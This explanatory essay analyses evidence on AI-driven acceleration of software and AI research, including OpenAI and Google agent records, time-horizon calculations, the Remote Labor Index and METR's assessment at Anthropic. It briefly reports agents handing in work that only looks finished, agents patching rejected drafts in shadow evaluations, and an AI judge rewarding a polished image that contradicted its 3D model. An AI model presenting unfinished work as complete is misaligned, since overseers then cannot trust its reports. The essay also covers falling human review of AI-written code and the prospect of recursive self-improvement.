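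Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. It has risen less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four platforms, and a growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

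The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to find users. Attention is also limited, so if a better to-do list replaces a worse one on someone's phone, total use does not change even though that person is better off. The authors found little sign that users were finding better apps in this way, but they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

App stores also exclude software that organisations build for themselves. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody has checked how well these in-house tools work or how much money they saved. Purchased software's share of US investment rose over the same period, so any replacement of purchased software with in-house tools has been too small to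 reverse that trend.

### Why engineers still have jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's account of why AI has not replaced software engineers fits these findings. They argue that a job is more than the tasks AI can do, and that when AI takes over some tasks, people spend more of their time specifying what they want and supervising the result. They point out that anyone who has hired an outside firm to write software knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what it should do.

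A clinic that wants a booking system, for example, has to decide who may see a patient's appointments, what happens when a doctor is ill and whether a patient can hold two slots at once. An agent can write code for whatever the clinic decides. It can also guess, but then someone at the clinic has to notice the bad guesses and take responsibility for them.

The account explains the employment of engineers better than it predicts the speed of progress, because a company could keep every engineer and still produce twice as much. Supervision may not remain a human job either. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took over much of the checking within months, and none of the available measures of quality got clearly worse. Deciding what to build seems more likely to stay with people, though the study offers no evidence about this.

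MIT Sloan reports that Demirer and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that it matters whether AI eases the later stages of the work as well as the first. Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much time. If review is the bottleneck, another coding agent will mostly add to the code waiting for review.

### Paid work outside programming

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for. The projects are worth $143,991 in total and come from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

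When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the July 2026 results, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

A sixfold rise in less than a year is fast, but some of it comes from more generous test conditions. The testers raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. They also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result from Fable 5 would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human work. A client who could tell in advance which jobs suit an agent would pay much less.

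The results are a reason not to apply software time horizons to other work. Fable 5 failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, although their median length was well within the 50% horizon that METR had measured for Mythos Preview, an older model. An agent's chance of success on these projects does not fall as the time a human needs increases. Agents still cannot do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some jobs that take a professional much longer.

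The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge to match the human judges' overall pass rate on earlier models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, which was nearly three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch, and the AI judge was not good enough at using the software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but an AI company could badly overestimate its progress if it relied on such a judge to measure it.

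Low scores on the index are weak evidence about AI research, which requires far more code than animation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but they consider its projects too self-contained for high scores to indicate that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, the index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client.

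OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This suggests that AI creates some work as well as replacing it, but OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The benchmark objection also applies to physical work. By 2025, leading models could outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models help people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of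 making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference means very little with so few successes, and the data cannot rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of finishing. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

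Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It shows that a model can score at expert level on a written test without making a novice who uses it an expert. The trial is less relevant to AI research, where the people are already skilled and agents can run most experiments on a computer without manual skill.

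### How much applies to an AI company

Forecasters of rapid progress can reply that field results lag behind the models. At the company with the target, developers' gains were still growing when the data ended in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Later tools therefore increased finished output as well as code, even though some of the gain in code was lost before release.

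Nobody can yet say how much of the growth comes from better models, because models improved while experience grew and the two effects can't be separated in the data. When He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each major release, they found one, but they found an equally large jump after a date in August 2025 when no model came out.

Organisations also take time to change. He and his colleagues compare AI with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work around them. The comparison is plausible and fits how slowly the gain has grown, but people could use it to excuse disappointing results for years, so it needs a test. If slow adaptation explains the disappointing results, teams that have used agents for a long time should begin to release more software, not just write more code.

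The most important reply for short timelines is that an AI company does not need the rest of the economy to adapt. Its researchers write much of their code for their own use. A program that tests one idea needs no marketing, no app store and perhaps no second user, so the loss between release and use largely disappears. AI has also helped most with new code. An AI company could therefore gain much more than the average software firm, and slow adoption elsewhere is poor evidence against automated research.

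Checking is harder to avoid in research, because a fault in an experiment can produce a believable wrong result that sends a team in the wrong direction for weeks, whereas a fault in a booking system may produce a complaint the same day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives some idea of how researchers are handling this. It examined code review in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher.

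Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although the gap vanishes when weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially low review rates, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some of the most automated work in AI development is therefore also the work that other people check least. Skipping review removes a bottleneck if the code is sound, but otherwise these developers will lose the time they saved to failed or misleading experiments.

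## Records of AI agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

In reports of 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its coding agents finish tasks assigned by its researchers. The tasks come from building new models, so the figures reflect automated research more closely than a benchmark or a study of ordinary software firms can. They also allow a direct comparison between time horizons on test problems and at work.

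### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI labelled the sessions using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines what happened in each one. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, then checked whether the agent had succeeded and whether the researcher had stepped in. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

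Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run slowed down overnight, a question that would take a person about three hours to answer. The agent blames a faulty network card, someone replaces the card, and the run recovers. This counts as a success in the two-to-four-hour group. If the researcher had to tell the agent to check the network first, it counts as a success with an intervention. If the researcher cancelled the run for some other reason, the task isn't counted, because nobody knows whether the agent was right.

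"Researcher" covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, which means many of the tasks are routine. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI gave estimates for tasks that agents had completed on their own.

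| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

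Agents do best when they read something and report on it, and worst when they build something that other work will depend on. Writing inference code is programming, and agents fail at it three times in four. They therefore cannot yet do part of the automated coder's job, so research judgement is not the only ability they lack. The 29% for environments also matters for recursive self-improvement, because reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new environments with reliable scoring.

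### What the agents are worth to researchers

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that each researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

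These figures measure input, and a researcher can spend a great deal on agents that achieve little. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

A survey of research staff gives a better idea of the agents' value. When OpenAI asked what people would trade to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents values six people with agents about as much as ten without, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. The answer about compute implies a smaller uplift of about 1.3, because in Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speed, losing 30% of experimental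 compute does as much harm as losing an uplift of that size.

Both results are far below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and close to Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55. They are rough because the question was hypothetical and some people may have imagined using older agents instead of none, in which case the full value of agents would be higher. Taken at face value, an uplift of 1.7 from 5.7 agent-workdays means that a day of an agent's work adds about as much as an hour of a researcher's.

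In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who had a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that the agents are useful for engineering, but it is little evidence of research judgement, since few people would hire a mid-career engineer to choose their research direction.

### Who had the ideas behind the new models

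OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas in its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who worked on pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped to carry the ideas out.

Infobae describes a change in the pre-training team for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on the same day as the November report. Researchers on the team said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, the post-training and safety monitoring staff credited people with every idea they named.

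This is the most direct public evidence on whether AI contributes research ideas at a leading company, but it is thin. It rests on a few people's memories, and people may remember their own part better. Credit for an idea that emerged in conversation is also hard to divide, even between two humans. The report does count against the strong version of the objection about judgement, that training on checkable tasks produces no useful research ideas. But it doesn't fully support the forecasters' case, because an agent that improves a researcher's idea still relies on the researcher to recognise that the improvement matters.

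Staff generally thought they were still better than the agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", plausible but poor work that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar also mentions assignments that looked finished but needed substantial correction. One pre-training researcher claimed to be a better judge than the agents of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

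### Google's figures

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in October that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models already helping to build their successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, states that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The two statements are compatible if Brin meant only that AI helps people who remain in charge.

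iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives some of the figures behind that verdict. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. Using the 75% as a measure of automation would therefore overstate it about sixfold. Gemini 4 Argon also solves only about half the problems in one of the company's internal tests.

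The share of fully delegated pull requests is growing quickly from a low base. It would reach half in the spring of 2030 if it kept rising by 0.9 percentage points a month, or around the middle of 2028 if it followed an S-curve, as adoption of new technologies often does. Neither date deserves much weight because there are only two measurements, but both are later than the dates the shortest forecasts give for an automated researcher.

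Google DeepMind based its assessment partly on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. It also tracks Gemini's score on an index of 92 tests. Since April the score has risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference is not statistically significant. Six months of data might easily be too little to detect a real acceleration of that size. Argon scored above the trend, which the company puts down to more investment and compute.

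Google has some reason to play down acceleration in a document about whether a model is safe to release, and Brin has some reason to play it up when presenting the model. Google's agents may also be weaker than its rivals'. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model a substantial advance for Google but was not tempted to use it instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

OpenAI has a comparable measure of its own progress, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on this index since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the field since late 2024, although the periods differ. This is evidence against a plateau, but the increase is much smaller than the doubling of pace that METR has estimated for Anthropic.

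### Benchmark horizons against company records

In November, Naam used both companies' records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He estimated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company, and compared it with the length that benchmarks imply for the same models. The benchmark length was 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. When he used the task lengths from the AI 2027 scenario instead, the ratios were 111 and 114.

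Naam also estimated that on 1 September the world's best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times his central estimate for the internal horizon at OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one for Google, about 9 minutes. The benchmark horizons for the same models would then be between six and seven hours.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer test, because the larger ones partly reflect the time it takes for the best model to come into everyday use. Even 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each would put real work 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or the extended METR trend would predict.

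In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections to this comparison, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The choice of measure matters because METR has published no horizons for the newest models, so the benchmark side of the comparison relies on ECI scores converted into hours. An error in the conversion could easily double or halve a horizon. But by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so explaining away a ratio of 33 would take an error of about 25 points, equal to a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's rate.

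Another possible explanation is that Anthropic might be far ahead. This could account for some of the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's records with the best models anywhere. It can't account for the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's models at work with benchmark estimates for those same models. A large lead could, however, make OpenAI a poor guide to how soon the first company will automate its research. Naam has too little data from Anthropic to settle that.

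The most damaging objection to an 80% horizon is that some tasks may be impossible. People check that benchmark problems have solutions, but nobody does this for requests at work. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to run an experiment on machines it has no permission to use. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

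### Changing tasks and automated grading

OpenAI measured the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and they chose different tasks as the agents improved. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the work and inference the rest, the average success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three-fifths, the average rises to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

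There is some sign that agents' work shifted toward tasks they do well. In January, they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, but by August they were doing notably more monitoring and technical help, where they now do best. This shift probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. October's success rate on inference code, the hardest kind of work, was 25%, so the shift could explain the rise only if almost all of March's work had been inference code. This comparison is loose, because the rates by type may include tasks of other lengths. OpenAI also says its researchers now delegate longer and more high-level work, which would tend to lower the average success rate.

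Researchers' choices about which tasks to give agents affect the level of measured performance as well as its trend. A researcher who knows that agents are bad at inference code may keep the hardest parts of it, so the 25% could overstate how well agents would do if they were given the whole job, including those parts.

Using an AI classifier to grade sessions adds more uncertainty. Suppose it grades 100 sessions and finds 30 successes, 40 failures and 30 unclear cases. Leaving out the unclear cases gives a success rate of 43%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The classifier may also miss faults that show up only weeks later, and agents are especially likely to leave such faults if their work often looks finished when it isn't.

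The bias could grow over time. If OpenAI's classifier favors polished work, as the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects did, part of the improvement since March comes from the grading. Errors in the estimates of human time would also affect every horizon calculated from them. OpenAI acknowledges that measures like these are "complex to develop and validate".

### How "doubling" and "almost flat" can both be true

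AI agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months, yet Naam describes very slow growth from much the same records. A rough calculation shows how both can be right. It fits METR's curve, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises, to OpenAI's two groups of tasks. The groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

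Two points are just enough to determine each month's curve. The March curve passes through 23% at 2.8 hours and 13% at 5.7 hours, and the October curve passes through 46% and 35% at the same durations. The other figures in this table are calculated from the curves.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
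| Success on a one-hour task | 46% | 63% | |
| Success on a 15-minute task | 77% | 81% | |

The agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. They had a lot of room to improve on tasks of several hours. On 15-minute tasks, they were already succeeding about three times in four, and the remaining failures were hard to eliminate. The time horizon at 50% success reflects the improvement on long tasks, whereas the horizon at 80% depends on the short ones.

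Extending these trends gives very different dates depending on the success rate. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and at that pace it would reach a work-month of 167 hours in the spring of 2029. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double and would not reach a work-month until around 2041. Malo and colleagues' extension of METR's benchmark trend reaches a work-month at 50% success in September 2027.

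OpenAI's own ECI rate of 16.4 points a year comes to about 9.6 points over seven months, or 1.9 doublings by the same rule of thumb. On real tasks, the 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times, roughly three-quarters as fast, and the 80% horizon grew by only 0.4 of a doubling. By this comparison, benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress somewhat at 50% success and about fivefold at 80%.

The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they come from extending the curve far below two hours, the lower limit of the shorter group. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be just under ten minutes, which is shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours either way. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, is close to the result here. That gives some reassurance, though both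 depend on the same company's grading.

Impossible tasks could change the answer even more. The next table repeats the calculation, assuming that some share of the tasks has no solution and judging agents only on the rest.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.0 hours | 15 to 26 minutes |
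| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would have more than doubled in seven months, so calling it "almost flat" would be wrong. The shares in the table are guesses. Even the 44 minutes in the last row is about a ninth of the six to seven hours that benchmarks imply for the same models. Impossible tasks could explain much of the slow growth that Naam found, but they probably can't account for the whole gap between the 80% horizon and the benchmarks.

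### How much reliability unattended research needs

A researcher who supervises agents can benefit a lot even if they succeed only half the time. Suppose the researcher gives four agents a three-hour task each and spends 20 minutes checking each result. At October's success rate of 46%, the agents will complete about two of the tasks, so the researcher gets nearly six hours of work for 80 minutes of checking. A longer 50% horizon therefore increases uplift, which may be why researchers spend so much on agents that fail more than half of these tasks.

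Research without supervision is harder because errors accumulate. A small project might consist of ten tasks of this length, each depending on the one before. If every task has a 46% chance of success and nobody corrects the failures, the project succeeds about once in 2,400 attempts. To finish the project half the time, an agent would need to succeed at each task 93% of the time, so even an 80% horizon is too lenient a standard.

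The agent is much more likely to finish the project if it can tell when it has failed and try again. With up to three independent attempts at each task, it would finish the project 18% of the time, and with up to five, 62% of the time. An AI company with enough compute could therefore get a useful automated researcher from an agent with a mediocre success rate, without waiting for the 80% horizon to grow.

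That calculation assumes that the agent recognises every failure and that its next attempt doesn't repeat the same mistake. The staff's complaints about work that only looks finished cast doubt on the first assumption, and the shadow evaluations, in which agents patched rejected drafts instead of starting again, cast doubt on both. Repeated attempts are also practical only when each one takes little time and computing. An agent can rerun a short script many times in an afternoon, but a bad decision about a large training run may use up weeks of computing before anyone finds out.

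## An outside assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine its internal data, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose which of their own records to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This is the strongest evidence so far against a current plateau.

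METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort equalled that of about two and a half people working full-time. They held some 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. In return for access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report.

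The evaluators saw the scores of unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. They therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements rather than making their own.

The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". Most but not all of the staff on the project accept the estimate of about two, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

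### How METR measured the change of pace

The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. That would make the AECI more relevant to automated research, but also more dependent on the kind of work companies can most easily train models to do.

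METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Since then, they have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the new rate brings about as much progress as two years at the old one. If the AECI had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting points into time horizons, the time horizon would have gone from doubling every six months to doubling in a little over three.

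Unreleased models make an important difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace.

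A single jump and a lasting speed-up look alike at first, but they diverge as new models arrive. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and has one extra jump of 6 points at the start, it will have risen 11 points after half a year, or 2.2 times the normal pace. After a full year it will have risen 16 points, or 1.6 times the normal pace. The measured acceleration should therefore shrink over time if nothing lasting has changed.

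METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9 times at Anthropic, up from the 1.7 times the company had reported in the system card (a technical report on a model) for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The increase is only weak evidence of a lasting change, since it is much smaller than METR's margin of error.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out some of the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

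Such assumptions matter because an index has to convert the share of tasks a model passes into units of ability. If a company's best models pass 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of a set of tasks in four successive years, the gains in percentage points are 30, 30 and 15, so progress halves in the last year. On a logistic scale, the type METR uses for time horizons, the gains are 1.39, 1.39 and 1.56, so progress speeds up by 12%. Gregory Lewis's complaint that ability has no natural units is therefore a practical problem here, because METR's headline figure is a ratio of two growth rates on one such scale.

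The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.4 could be more accurate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would favour the higher figure. The benchmark data alone are therefore good evidence of some acceleration but much weaker evidence of a twofold acceleration. METR's judgement of "about two" also draws on internal evidence that it could not publish.

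### What "80% due to AI" means

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says this subjective estimate carries substantial uncertainty.

One approach is to rule out other causes. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster. Training compute may still have grown a great deal, but growth at the old rate would not explain a doubling in the rate of progress. The finding does not cover compute for experiments, which might also have increased.

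New staff may also have contributed to the speed-up. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Subtracting the effects of other causes can't give AI's precise share unless someone has measured them all, and there is no comparison year in which Anthropic had the same staff but no AI.

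If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would move at 1.2 times the old pace without the AI help it has gained since October 2025. That help therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. This table repeats the calculation across METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Multiplier from AI if it explains half the increase | Multiplier from AI if it explains 80% |
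|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 |

"Mostly due to AI" could thus mean that the extra AI help has raised Anthropic's pace by an eighth or that it has more than doubled it. (AI's total effect is larger than these figures, because staff were already using AI before October 2025.)

The other method starts from uplift and works forward to the pace of progress, and its result depends on whose uplift estimate one uses. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.67. Kwa's central estimate, an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone in the spring of 2026, would raise the pace by a factor of 1.44. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that explains about 61% of the increase. The twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in October would nearly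 triple the pace, which is more than the whole acceleration METR measured.

METR's 80% falls between those results, so it is plausible, but the calculation gives it little support. The evidence that AI was a major cause is stronger than the evidence for any particular share. Staff described a mechanism that fits the timing, since heavy use of agents grew over the same months. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

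### Anthropic's own measures of its progress

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster they could work with the most capable internal model than without AI. The average was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. If nine people reported a fivefold gain and one reported a 75-fold gain, the average would be 12, even though nobody gave a number close to that.

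Anthropic is also cautious about its most widely quoted output figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

METR had objected to Anthropic's use of surveys before. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and used a staff survey to support this. METR reviewed this argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

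In that case, METR criticised a survey that supported a reassuring conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR later thought it had found such an acceleration. It was therefore consistent when it discounted the October polls, even though they favoured its own estimate.

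That same month, METR (2026) described a larger and better survey, which asked people how they divide their working time, how much they use AI for each activity and how much money it would take to get them to give up their AI tools. The last question resembles OpenAI's question about trading away headcount, and at least makes people compare AI with something that has a price.

Another Anthropic measure does not depend on how productive people feel. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and none of it counted as fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how those models classify work as "led" by Claude.

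Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Other dates also fit the data. If the share of projects kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass half in early 2027 and reach 100% in early 2028. On an S-curve through the same two figures, it would pass half in October 2026 and reach 90% around February 2027. A large share of all projects could also include only a small share of the important ones, so even an accurate forecast of this measure might not show when AI will be able to do the hardest research.

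### The threshold of a twofold speed-up

A doubling of research pace has become an important reference point in Anthropic's statements about risk. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

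According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

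METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but says those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic published more estimates after its August report. In September, by Zvi's account, it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and the figure in the Haiku card was 1.7. These figures are not fully comparable with the August statement, which compared Anthropic's research with what it would achieve without AI. The 1.7 compares growth in the AECI with growth in an earlier period, when staff already had AI help. Someone could accept all of METR's central figures and still be unsure whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

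Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration is a reasonable reading of the estimate of about two. But the choice of comparison makes both her view and Anthropic's earlier denial less certain than a single number makes them seem.

### How the findings bear on the three objections

METR's assessment is strongest as evidence against a plateau. Even the lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, means Anthropic is progressing slightly faster than before, and the unreleased models extend the data to October 2026. It is therefore very hard to argue that capability growth is already stalling at Anthropic, which is the strong version of the objection about trends.

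The assessment is less informative about the next few years. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. The 12-month period also ends before 2028, when OpenAI's spending projections imply that growth in compute will slow. The finding is better evidence for an automated researcher in 2027 than for continued acceleration into the 2030s.

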